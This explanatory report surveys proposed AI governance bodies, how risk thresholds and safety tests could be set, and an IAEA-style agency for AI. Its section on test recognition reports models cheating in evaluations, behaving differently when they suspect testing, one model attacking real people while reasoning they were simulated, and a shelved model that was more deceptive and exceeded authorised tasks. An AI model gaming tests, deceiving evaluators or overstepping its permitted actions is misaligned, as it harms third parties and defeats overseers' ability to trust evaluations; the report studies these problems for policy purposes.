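# Institutions proposed for governing AI: an international agency, coordination committees and oversight boards

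## What bodies have been proposed to govern AI, and what would each do?

AI governance is the work of deciding what AI systems may do, how to test them and who answers for the results. Ordinary laws, courts and regulators already do much of this. Since the mid-2010s, scholars, companies and governments have also proposed new bodies, and four designs come up repeatedly. An international AI agency would be a treaty organisation that writes rules for AI and checks whether member states follow them. Its usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. A governance coordination committee would be a small office that follows a technology, looks for gaps between existing rules and gets others to fill them, without regulating anybody itself. A self-regulatory organisation takes fees from an industry and polices its members under a public regulator's supervision,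 as the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) does with American stockbrokers. A company can also appoint an oversight board, a panel of outsiders that reviews its decisions, as Facebook did for its rulings on users' posts. Most of the debate concerns frontier models, which are the AI models at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time.

### Terms

Seven terms recur in these proposals, and each can be illustrated with an example from driving. A *metric* is a defined quantity that somebody measures, such as the concentration of alcohol in a driver's blood or, for an AI model, the share of test questions that draw a dangerous answer. A *threshold* is the value of the metric at which a duty, restriction or refusal applies, such as the drink-drive limit. *Verification* is checking by an outside party, as when a police officer breathalyses a driver instead of taking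 the driver's word. *Certification* is a formal finding that a person, product, company or country meets a standard, such as a driving licence. *Hard law* consists of rules that courts or states can enforce, such as the ban on driving over the alcohol limit. *Soft law* consists of codes, standards and principles that they cannot enforce directly, such as the advice in Britain's Highway Code to leave a two-second gap in fast traffic. *Capture* occurs when a regulator serves those it regulates instead of the public, as when a driving examiner passes a local driving school's pupils too easily because he hopes for a job there.

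Hard and soft law overlap more than those definitions suggest. A British court can treat a breach of the Highway Code's advice as evidence of fault, and codes for AI could work the same way. Wallach and Marchant (2018), in *An Agile Ethical/Legal Model for the International and National Governance of AI*, cite the US Federal Trade Commission, which treats a company's failure to keep a public commitment as deception of consumers. Such deception is illegal, so a voluntary code becomes partly enforceable once a company publicly signs it.

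One weakness of thresholds is that they depend on stable definitions. In autumn 2026 the US government was pressing its partners to say "super intelligence" instead of "AI", and an executive order of 29 September defined the new term to cover everything the old one did. Bello (2026), in *Canada and Europe Need a Way to See the AI They Cannot Access*, objects that superintelligence already meant something else, roughly AI that is smarter than humans in every area. If every system counts as superintelligent, even a spam filter, the word can no longer mark the point where closer checks begin.

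### Why existing regulators might not be enough

The oldest argument for a new body is that AI develops faster than law can respond. Wallach and Marchant call this the *pacing problem* in *Toward the agile and comprehensive international governance of AI and robotics* (2019). They argue that AI development is accelerating while legislation, regulation and judicial review are slowing down. Much of the delay comes from the bureaucratic steps and safeguards that regulators must complete before a rule takes effect. Wallach and Marchant therefore predict that suitable rules will not be in place when new applications begin to affect society. Legislatures that wait for clarity may also wait a long time, because even developers are very unsure about future risks and uses, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency.

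Another difficulty is that AI raises questions about weapons, privacy, competition, employment and criminal justice, among other subjects, and no single agency has authority over all of them. When many organisations respond at once, they can produce overlapping codes. Gary Marchant and Wendell Wallach, in Issues in Science and Technology's *Coordinating Technology Governance*, counted more than a dozen significant soft-law initiatives for nanotechnology alone, with nobody in a position to reconcile them.

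Johnson and Bowman (2021), in *A Survey of Instruments and Institutions Available for the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that AI applications often operate across national borders, which limits what any national law can achieve. They think national regulators can still handle self-driving cars and drones, because it is clear whose rules apply. Frontier models are harder for one country to regulate, because the company that trains a model is based in one country while the people it could harm live in many. Bello adds that the most capable models are often unreleased, so governments elsewhere may have no way to examine them.

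The pacing problem also applies to treaties. Johnson and Bowman note that treaties take years to negotiate, bind only the states that join and do not bind private companies. Their example is the Cartagena Protocol on genetically modified organisms, which the United States, Canada and Australia had not ratified. Speed is therefore a reason to prefer light bodies that work through soft law, while the need to govern AI across borders is a reason to prefer an organisation of states backed by a treaty. Much of the disagreement between the proposals depends on which concern a writer takes more seriously.

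### Five jobs

A body can do five different jobs, and many proposals combine several of them under one name. Suppose the worry is that a model will help its users break into computer networks. The first job is to gather evidence on how often models do this and how much it helps attackers. The second is to set a standard, perhaps that a model may comply with no more than one such request in ten thousand (an illustrative figure). The third is verification, in which an outsider runs the tests or at least inspects the company's own tests. The fourth is enforcement, which means imposing a fine, a ban on sale or some other penalty if the model fails. The fifth is to decide individual cases, such as whether a particular model may go on sale next week or whether the company was right to cut off a particular customer.

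Gathering evidence mostly takes access and expertise, while enforcing rules takes the power to withhold something from those who break them. Governments have been much readier to agree to evidence-gathering. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock* (2026) found that most existing efforts go no further than transparency, risk classification or voluntary restraint. In September 2026, leaders and ministers from 21 countries, together with the European Commission, asked UN members to consider a new international body. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, lists its suggested tasks as setting standards, verifying compliance and convening states when AI capabilities cross agreed thresholds, but does not list penalties.

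The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a Washington think tank, expected AI to be governed by a patchwork of institutions with different memberships rather than by a single body. It expected these institutions to be adapted from existing organisations more often than built from scratch.

The table compares the four designs job by job. The international agency's column is based on the IAEA, the self-regulatory organisation's on FINRA, and the oversight board's on Facebook's Oversight Board. No full coordination committee existed when Marchant and Wallach argued for one, so its column is based on their plans.

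| | International AI agency | Governance coordination committee | Self-regulatory organisation | Company oversight board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founder | States | A government, a foundation or a public-private partnership | An industry, with a government's approval | One company |
| Source of authority | A treaty | Reputation; no legal power | Membership rules, with a public regulator behind them | The company's own charter |
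| Money | Dues from member states | Undecided: public funds, a foundation, industry or a mixture | Fees from member companies | The company, through a trust |
| Gather evidence | Yes, from declarations and inspections | Yes, by collecting other people's research | Yes, from its members | Only for the cases before it |
| Set standards | Yes | No, but it recommends and brokers them | Yes, for its members | Partly: it interprets company rules and advises on changes |
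| Verify | Yes | Partly: it could score programmes against their stated goals | Yes | Little |
| Enforce | Weakly: it reports breaches, and states respond | No | Yes, by fines and expulsion | No: it relies on the company to comply |
| Decide individual cases | Seldom, and then about states | No | Yes, about its members | Yes; this is its main job |

The money row helps to explain why critics raise the risk of capture so often. A body like FINRA is funded by fees from the firms it polices, and an oversight board is funded by the one company it reviews. Even an agency modeled on the IAEA would collect dues from the states it inspects, though an agency with many paying members can survive the loss of one more easily than a board can survive the loss of its only funder. Marchant and Wallach thought that industry money alone would be a poor way to fund their committee, because of real or perceived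 conflicts of interest. In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...*, Steele (2026) concludes from the history of finance that self-regulatory bodies can fill a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight.

### Seven models of international institution

Many other designs have been proposed besides these four. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, collects forty-nine proposals for new AI institutions and sorts them by function into seven models.

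1. *Scientific consensus-building.* Experts establish what is known and leave policy to governments, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does. The UN's scientific panel on AI, whose first thematic brief is the subject of Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026), belongs here.
2. *Political consensus-building and norm-setting.* States meet to agree on principles, usually as soft law. The G7, the G20 and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) are the familiar examples.
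3. *Coordination of policy and regulation.* An organisation aligns national rules, and sometimes certifies industries or countries, much as the International Civil Aviation Organization does for air travel. A coordination committee fits best under this heading, although its inventors first designed it for the United States alone.
4. *Enforcement of standards or restrictions.* The tools include bans, licences, export controls and inspections. The international AI agency belongs here, and the review describes proposals of this type as particularly widespread.
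5. *Stabilisation and emergency response.* The Financial Stability Board, which brings together central bankers, finance ministries and supervisors, is the usual precedent for a body that would look for systemic weaknesses and coordinate the response to a crisis.
6. *International joint research.* States pool money and scientists, as at the European particle physics laboratory CERN. Some versions would also forbid everyone else to do the same research.
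7. *Distribution of benefits and access.* Gavi, the vaccine alliance, is an example: it brings a technology to countries that would otherwise go without.

The review covers only international institutions, so its list leaves out self-regulatory organisations and company oversight boards. The IAEA appears as an example of both coordination and enforcement, its nuclear fuel bank appears under the distribution of benefits, and its convention on early notification of nuclear accidents appears under emergency response. A call for "an IAEA for AI" therefore leaves unclear which of the IAEA's functions the speaker wants to copy. The calls made in 2023 varied even more widely. Nabil notes in *Global AI Governance and the United Nations* that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wanted something like the IAEA, while Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, wanted something like CERN, and that the two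 bodies would have little in common in design or function. Nabil proposes that the UN start AI programmes inside its existing agencies.

The review also describes alternatives to founding new institutions. A country can regulate at home and let the effects spill over abroad, or states can apply existing international law to AI or adapt existing organisations. The review warns that recent trends in world politics often push states towards the last two options. It does not always assess how well each model works, so the count of forty-nine proposals measures interest in new institutions but is little evidence of their chances.

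### Chronology, 2013 to 2026

- May 2013: Marchant and Wallach (2013), in *Governing the Governance of Emerging Technologies*, proposed the coordination committee at a conference in Phoenix.
- 2015: They published a fuller version in Issues in Science and Technology, with AI as a candidate for a pilot.
- 2018: France and Canada envisaged an intergovernmental panel on AI, according to *International AI Institutions*.
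- May and June 2019: The OECD and then the G20 adopted AI principles, as Johnson and Bowman recount.
- October 2020: Facebook's Oversight Board began to take cases.
- 2023: Nabil recorded support for a global AI body from Altman, Sunak and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres.
- August 2025: The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance.
- June and July 2026: G7 leaders met AI executives at Évian, and the Global Dialogue held its first session in Geneva, both events in Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026).
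- July 2026: The Trump administration was considering an independent body to vet AI models, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026).
- 22 September 2026: The Dutch government published the 21-country call that Stanciuc reported.
- 23 September 2026: AI company heads appealed to the UN, the subject of Slashdot's *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs Urge UN Countries to Cooperate on AI Safety Standards* (2026).
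- 29 September 2026: AI executives and President Trump signed a "morally binding" commitment, which Görgen (2026), in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*, criticised as self-regulation.
- 13 October 2026: Researchers asked for a body with powers of enforcement, according to Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026).
- 9 November 2026: Canada released the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026).
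- 24 November 2026: Guterres's appeal for a global framework on AI risks made the news in Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026).

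## How would a body decide when an AI system is safe enough?

If a body proposes a ceiling of one harmful request in ten thousand, as in the earlier hacking example, it has to explain how testers could measure such a rate and why one in ten thousand is acceptable when one in a thousand is not. Testing can help measure the rate, but it cannot determine how much harm people should accept.

### From a harm to a rule

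In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) examined how aviation, nuclear power, shipping and other industries set their limits, and what AI regulators could borrow from them. Getting from a harm to a rule takes roughly five steps.

1. *Name the harm.* "Cyberattacks" is too vague, because criminals broke into networks long before AI. Koessler and colleagues suggest a test from law (would the harm have occurred but for the model?) and usually prefer to count only the extra harm that AI causes. The body also has to fix a period and a place. Here the harm could be serious break-ins anywhere in the world, within a year of the model's release, that the attackers could not have managed without it.
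2. *Choose a metric.* Nobody can count next year's break-ins today, so testers need something they can observe now, such as the share of harmful requests that the model complies with. A *risk model* connects this metric to the harm by mapping the path between them: an attacker asks for help, the model complies, the help is good enough to use, and the victim's defences fail.
3. *Build the test.* Testers write the requests, decide which tools the model may use and how often an attacker may rephrase, and agree on what counts as compliance.
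4. *Set the threshold.* The body works backwards from the harm, much as the IAEA starts from the amount of nuclear material in a bomb when it defines a "significant quantity". Suppose attackers will make a million requests a year, one in ten of the requests that the model answers will lead to a serious break-in, and the public will tolerate ten extra break-ins a year. (All these figures are invented.) The model may then answer 100 requests in a million, or one in ten thousand. If attackers turn out to make ten million requests, the limit has to be ten times stricter.
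5. *Say what follows.* Crossing the threshold could trigger more tests, a notice to the company's board or the regulator, extra safeguards, or a ban on release until the risk falls. In the EU, the European Commission has been able since 2 August 2026 to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

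### How much risk is acceptable, and to whom?

Security researchers could investigate whether attackers will make a million requests and how often the answers would work. Deciding that ten extra break-ins a year is tolerable is a political choice that no experiment can settle, and the final threshold depends on that choice as much as on the technical estimates.

Other industries have made this choice openly. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely should not exceed one in a billion per hour of flight. Britain's nuclear regulator treats the risk that a plant will kill a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per year, and as broadly acceptable below one in a million. When a risk falls between two such limits, many industries require operators to keep reducing it until the cost of further reduction would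 be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit.

Koessler and colleagues found that most regulators seem to have copied their numbers from other industries or countries. Many use the same limit for an individual's risk of death, one in a million per year. They agree much less about disasters. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the yearly probability they accept ranges from one in a million to one in a hundred billion. The looser figure comes from British rules on transporting dangerous substances and the stricter one from Swiss rules on fixed installations and tunnels, so the activities differ as well as the countries. Still, a 100,000-fold gap suggests that there is no obvious number for an AI body to adopt.

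Few regulators have set an acceptable level of risk by weighing costs and benefits. Shipping regulators are an exception. They estimated the economic benefit aviation produces per death and applied that ratio to ships, using company revenues to measure the benefit. This method would work poorly for AI because many of the possible benefits, such as scientific discoveries, may never appear in a company's revenue.

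A body also has to decide whose risk counts. American nuclear rules cover risks to individuals within one mile of a plant and to the wider population within 50 miles. American oil and gas facilities face stricter limits near schools, hospitals and prisons. An AI company sells its services worldwide, so Koessler and colleagues think the area considered for AI may have to be unlimited. They think regulators have the most legitimacy to set the acceptable level of risk, because otherwise companies set it implicitly each time they release a model. But a national regulator answers only to its own public. This is one of the better arguments for involving an international body in the political part of the decision, even if national institutes do all the testing.

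One official can have too much control over the decision. Under the American arrangements for testing models before release, the director of the National Security Agency both sets a classified threshold for cyber capability and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that no outside expert can catch mistakes.

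### Three kinds of threshold

Most proposals base their thresholds on training compute, capability or estimated risk. The last row of the table shows how Koessler and colleagues recommend using each.

| | Training compute | Capability | Estimated risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it measures | Operations used to train the model | What the model can do in tests | Likelihood and severity of harm |
| Main strength | Cheap to calculate, even before training | Closer to the harm | Measures the harm itself |
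| How to evade it | Spend compute on running the model instead; under-report | Test the model with poor tools or little effort | Choose optimistic assumptions |
| What makes it out of date | Bigger training runs, better algorithms | Models that reach the top score | New attackers, defences or rival models |
| Recommended use | First filter | Main trigger for safeguards | Guide to setting capability thresholds |

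#### Training compute

Heim and Koessler (2024) argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* that training compute is the best first filter available. A developer can estimate it before training starts, and the owner of the computers can check it without learning the developer's secrets. It also tracks cost, so a high threshold spares small firms. They calculate that one Nvidia A100, a chip for training AI, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its rated speed. At that rate, a training run of 10^25 operations would occupy about 53,000 of these chips for a week.

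The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The provider must then notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and maintain good cybersecurity. The Commission can also designate a model below this threshold if its capabilities are equivalent. An American executive order of 2023 required reports for models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists that order as revoked and the EU threshold as still in force.

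Training runs have been outgrowing the EU's compute threshold. Heim and Koessler estimated that training compute grows about fourfold a year, and three years at that pace would multiply it by 64. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) still described 10^25 operations as the frontier. By summer 2025, France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own firms, and experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported a revision, according to Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (2025). The Commission can change the threshold without new legislation. An internal note listed a review among the Commission's priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). But in April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in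 *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had not committed to an update and that tens of models looked likely to cross the threshold in the coming months.

It isn't obvious whether a compute threshold should rise or fall over time. Heim and Koessler point out that better algorithms let developers build the same capabilities with less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold. Evidence that models just above it are harmless would be a reason to raise it.

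A developer can also build a powerful model while staying below a training compute threshold. Ansari describes several methods, including fine-tuning an existing smaller model and reusing parts of other models. Using extra computation when the model runs is the hardest method to catch with a training threshold, because it adds nothing to the training total. In Ansari's illustration, a capability that takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10^24 in a model that reasons at length or makes many attempts. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that regulators rely on companies' own compute figures and have no independent technical way to check them.

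Heim and Koessler never proposed that compute should decide whether a model is safe, so part of this criticism doesn't apply to them. But the main concern with a filter is what it misses, and a dangerous model below the compute threshold may never reach the closer tests unless somebody notices it.

#### Capability

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer must add safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, gives two examples. A model reaches "CB-1" if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It reaches "CB-2" if it could stand in for the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that the model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

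These thresholds are tied much more closely to the harm than a count of operations is, and they would catch a small model that was unusually good at chemistry. They also leave a lot to judgment, since two competent testers could disagree about when help becomes "meaningful". A test shows only what the testers managed to get the model to do, so a company that wants a low score can supply poor tools or stop trying early.

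Scores can also be too high. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. A model that exploits a flaw in the test environment can appear to have completed a difficult task without having the skill the task was meant to measure.

Tests also become less useful as models improve. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, it reported in *ARC-AGI-3* that humans could solve all of the test's environments, while the best AI models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%, a result that ARC Prize verified and Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. A test is *saturated* when models reach the top score, because it can no longer show which of them is more capable or how far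 their abilities exceed what it measures.

That 100% came from a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. The same model scored 70.3% on the standard setup. ARC-AGI-3 is not a safety test, but if a rule had required extra safeguards for any model scoring at least 80% on it, no model would have come close to triggering the rule in March. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra would have triggered it on the adapted setup but not on the standard one. A capability threshold therefore has to specify the tools, the number of attempts and the software around the model, and somebody has to keep replacing the test.

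#### Estimated risk

A risk threshold applies directly to the harm, as the aviation and nuclear limits do. For example, a regulator might forbid a model from raising the yearly probability of a billion-dollar cyberattack by more than a tenth of a percentage point. The regulator can measure every danger in the same units, such as expected deaths or dollars of damage, and so treat cyberattacks and biological weapons consistently. It can also let companies find the cheapest way to meet the limit.

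Nobody can estimate these risks well. Koessler and colleagues note that there have been few past incidents to learn from, and that the relevant knowledge is divided between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about who might want to misuse them. A company can exploit this uncertainty by choosing assumptions that produce a convenient answer. One remedy is to have separate assessors judge how much the model helps with each step, such as acquiring, growing or releasing a pathogen. The final number is then harder to manipulate because no single assessor produces it.

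Counting only the extra harm a model adds creates another loophole. If a rival has already released a similar model, a company can argue that its own adds almost nothing to the danger. Every company could win approval with that argument while the total risk kept rising. For this reason, Koessler and colleagues want regulators to clearly define the baseline for measuring extra harm.

One recommendation is that companies and regulators use risk estimates to set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability tests. A risk estimate that is too unreliable to be the sole basis for a release decision can still show that a threshold is far too loose.

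### What 30,000 clean tests can show

Return to the ceiling of one harmful answer in ten thousand requests. Suppose testers send the model *n* harmful requests and it refuses them all. If its true failure rate is *p*, and the tests are independent, the chance of a clean record is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance drops to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 300 clean tests, the bound is 1%. Lowering it to one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean tests, or about 47,000 tests if one fails.

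That is feasible for a chatbot, since a computer can send the requests and grade most of the answers. Much stricter limits would take too long to test. Testing aviation's limit of a one-in-a-billion chance of failure per flight-hour would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years of flying. Aircraft engineers can instead calculate the risk from the failure rates of individual parts, accounting for backup systems. AI developers can't do the same because they don't understand well enough why their models fail.

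The calculation also depends on assumptions that AI tests often break. One is that the tests are independent. If testers write 100 requests and produce 300 rewordings of each, they have 30,000 tests, but the model may treat all the rewordings of a request alike. In the worst case, they have only 100 independent tests, and the bound is 3% instead of 0.01%.

The test requests must also resemble the real ones. Suppose 1% of real attackers use a trick the testers never thought of, and it works half the time. The true failure rate is then at least 0.5%, or 50 times the ceiling, no matter how many tests the model has passed. Attackers also don't choose requests at random. Once one finds a trick that works, others will copy it, and the failure rate will rise.

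### When the model recognises the test

The rule of three also assumes that the model behaves in the test as it would in use. The AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a test before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2, and in 96% of runs the model considered that it might be under evaluation. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings, gives this figure.

If the same share applied to the 30,000 clean tests, only 1,200 of them would show no sign that the model suspected a test. Those 1,200 alone would give an upper bound of 3/1,200, or one in 400, instead of one in 10,000. Testers would need about 750,000 clean tests to collect 30,000 without signs of suspicion. These figures are only a rough illustration, because a model can suspect a test and still behave as it would otherwise, and it can also recognise a test without writing anything about it.

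A model's suspicion that it is being tested matters to the extent that it changes the model's behaviour, and there is little public evidence on how much it does. Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2 examined the model's internal activity as well as its words. The auditors' tools linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% for the earlier Opus 5. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, points out that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect.

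The worst case is a model that deliberately behaves well in tests. Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates AI models, warns that a model that can deceive and recognise tests could look harmless to evaluators and act differently afterwards. According to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, Apollo had already seen so much awareness of testing in an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, that it did not expect to learn much about the model's alignment (whether its goals match what its developers intended) without substantial further experiments. Apollo wants outside evaluators to have "white-box" access to a model's internal workings. They could then look for signs that the model suspects a test without saying so, or intervene inside the model during a test.

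Believing that nothing is real can also make a model behave worse. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity tests, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task by tampering with software they relied on. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues reran the situation in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

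Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the setting as simulated. That seems right. A clean record, however, is weaker evidence than it used to be, which is a problem for a rule that asks for 30,000 clean tests, because the rule relies entirely on that record.

### Thresholds that companies set for themselves

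Companies already set many of the thresholds in use. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 of them promised to define the point at which severe risks from a model would be intolerable, but their record since then is mixed.

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within its authorised tasks. So a company will sometimes hold back a valuable product because it fails the company's own standard. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

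Anthropic, by contrast, dropped a more demanding promise in February 2026, when it abandoned its unilateral commitments to pause. Critics cited that decision in November, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*. A company that pauses alone bears the whole burden, and the public gets little protection if a rival releases a similar model a month later. By September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was calling for the whole industry to slow down. He wanted third-party evaluators and a waiver from antitrust law so that companies could coordinate on safety, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*. Constantin notes that Amodei did not mention that Europe had put much of this into law in August 2025.

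A company that sets its own threshold can also change it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, updated the company's thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. There can be good reasons for such changes, since a threshold that nobody updates becomes outdated, as the EU's has. But it is hard for outsiders to tell whether a company is correcting a threshold or changing it for convenience. In the September system card, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, and released the model. Koessler and colleagues found that verbal limits of this kind are very uncommon in regulation. Outsiders can more easily check whether a numerical limit has been met.

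Outside review helps, but so far the companies have often controlled its terms. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed part of Anthropic's August report for METR, a research group that evaluates AI models. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto their review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing and the reviewers did not change their conclusions, which reflects well on the company's conduct in this instance. A public body would still want reviewers who did not need the company's permission to publish.

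### Set thresholds now, or wait?

The main argument for acting now is that companies already decide how much risk is acceptable. Each time a company releases a frontier model, it accepts some probability of harm on everyone else's behalf, even if it never states that probability. Koessler and colleagues add that a limit fixed in advance makes it harder for a company to rationalize accepting a bad result. Debates about how to value lives, or how cautious to be under uncertainty, will also take a long time, which is a reason to start them early.

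People who would rather wait can point to the EU, whose lawmakers chose a numerical threshold when the field was moving fast. In April 2026 the Commission was still deciding what to do about it. Companies plan around a published threshold, so frequent changes disrupt their plans. A premature risk limit could be worse than none if it led companies to produce reassuring estimates without real evidence. And AI, like electricity, has so many uses that no regulator can foresee all the consequences of one model.

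These objections are strongest against a strict numerical limit on risk. They are much weaker against a compute threshold that only requires a company to notify a regulator and run tests, because a mistake would lead only to some unnecessary paperwork and testing. Capability thresholds fall in between. Koessler and colleagues would let risk estimates inform decisions but not determine them until the estimates become more reliable.

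Waiting also relies on measurement improving, but in some respects it is getting worse. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes from pre-release tests that several properties that let humans monitor AI systems are weakening. A body that waits for better tests could end up with more capable models and less informative results. Whenever it acts, it will need a rule for whether a model can be released when its tests are inconclusive. More testing may make such cases rarer, but it is a political question who should bear the risk in the meantime.

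## How would an AI agency modelled on the nuclear one work?

The IAEA has spent nearly seventy years checking that countries with civilian nuclear programmes are not secretly building bombs. It has numerical limits, inspectors and a way to report violations to the UN Security Council, and people who worry about AI want an AI agency to have all three. The IAEA's other main job is helping countries use nuclear technology, and without that help many of them would have had little reason to let the inspectors in.

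### The nuclear bargain

In 1946 the United States, Britain and Canada proposed an earlier and much more ambitious plan, under which an international organisation would have exclusive control of atomic power, from the ownership of raw materials to the running of power plants. The plan failed because the Soviet Union distrusted their motives and rejected it. Seven years later President Eisenhower proposed nearly the opposite to the UN. Governments would spread nuclear materials and expertise widely instead of restricting access to them, and the countries that received them would give up the search for a bomb. In *Weapons of Mass Disruption*, the legal scholar Simon Chesterman (2021) calls this idea idealistic in a different way.

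The IAEA's statute, which came into force in 1957, required the agency to promote peaceful nuclear energy and, as far as it could, to keep its help from serving any military purpose. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promised never to acquire them and to let the IAEA inspect all their nuclear material. In return, they kept the right to civilian nuclear technology. The five countries that had already tested a bomb kept their weapons and promised only to negotiate in good faith about giving them up.

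Every member state has a seat in the IAEA's General Conference, which meets once a year, but a 35-member Board of Governors makes most decisions about inspection. The outgoing Board designates 13 of the members, choosing countries with advanced nuclear technology, and the General Conference elects the other 22. The leading nuclear countries are therefore almost sure of a seat, though none has a veto.

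Under a safeguards agreement, a country keeps accounts of its nuclear material and declares where the material is. Inspectors check the accounts by weighing and measuring the material, and they leave seals and cameras in place between visits. In 1997, after Iraq had hidden a weapons programme, the Board approved a supplement called the Additional Protocol. Countries that accept it also declare their uranium mines, their nuclear research and the factories that make equipment such as centrifuges. Inspectors can then visit more places at short notice and swab surfaces for traces of undeclared work. More than 140 countries have brought the protocol into force, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require them to.

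If a country breaks its agreement, the Board can tell it to comply. The Board can also cut off the agency's help and report the breach to the Security Council. Only the Council can impose sanctions that bind every country, and any of its five permanent members can block them.

### Eight kilograms of plutonium

The IAEA treats eight kilograms of plutonium as a "significant quantity", meaning roughly the amount from which somebody could make a bomb after the usual losses in manufacture. The Nagasaki bomb contained about six kilograms. For highly enriched uranium, the figure is 25 kilograms of the isotope uranium-235. Inspectors use these figures to decide how much material has to go missing before the loss matters. The figures do not limit what a country may own, and Japan legally owns more than 40 tonnes of plutonium.

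They also need to know how quickly they have to detect a loss. The agency estimates that a country could turn plutonium metal into bomb parts in seven to ten days, while plutonium still inside spent reactor fuel would take one to three months and low-enriched uranium up to a year. Its traditional goal is to detect a loss of separated plutonium within a month, of plutonium in spent fuel within three months, and of low-enriched uranium within a year. If the agency's estimate is right, a month is too slow for plutonium metal. Presumably the agency accepts this because inspecting more often would cost more.

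The accounting itself is simple:

missing material = (opening stock + arrivals − departures) − closing stock

If a store starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg and ships out 30 kg, it should hold 110 kg. If inspectors measure 109 kg, the missing kilogram is an eighth of a significant quantity and may be only a measurement error. Errors matter much more at a large plant. One that handles 8,000 kg a year and measures it to within 1% could lose 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, without the accounts clearly showing it. This is why inspectors also use cameras and seals.

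The IAEA had a great advantage in setting these numbers because one extra bomb was too many, so nobody had to argue about how much harm to accept. An AI agency would first have to settle how many extra break-ins, or what chance of a disaster, the public will tolerate.

### Swapping plutonium for computer chips

The right-hand column below sketches how each part of the nuclear system might carry over to AI, though no treaty has settled any of it.

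| Part | Nuclear agency | AI agency |
|---|---|---|
| What countries declare | Nuclear material and sites; under the Additional Protocol, also mines, research and equipment factories | Data centres, stocks of AI chips, large training runs, results of safety tests |
| What inspectors count | Kilograms of plutonium and uranium | Chips, and the compute used in training |
| What sets off an alarm | Eight kilograms of plutonium missing | An undeclared training run above an agreed size |
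| How fast inspectors must notice | Within a month for separated plutonium | Before a hidden group of chips could finish such a run |
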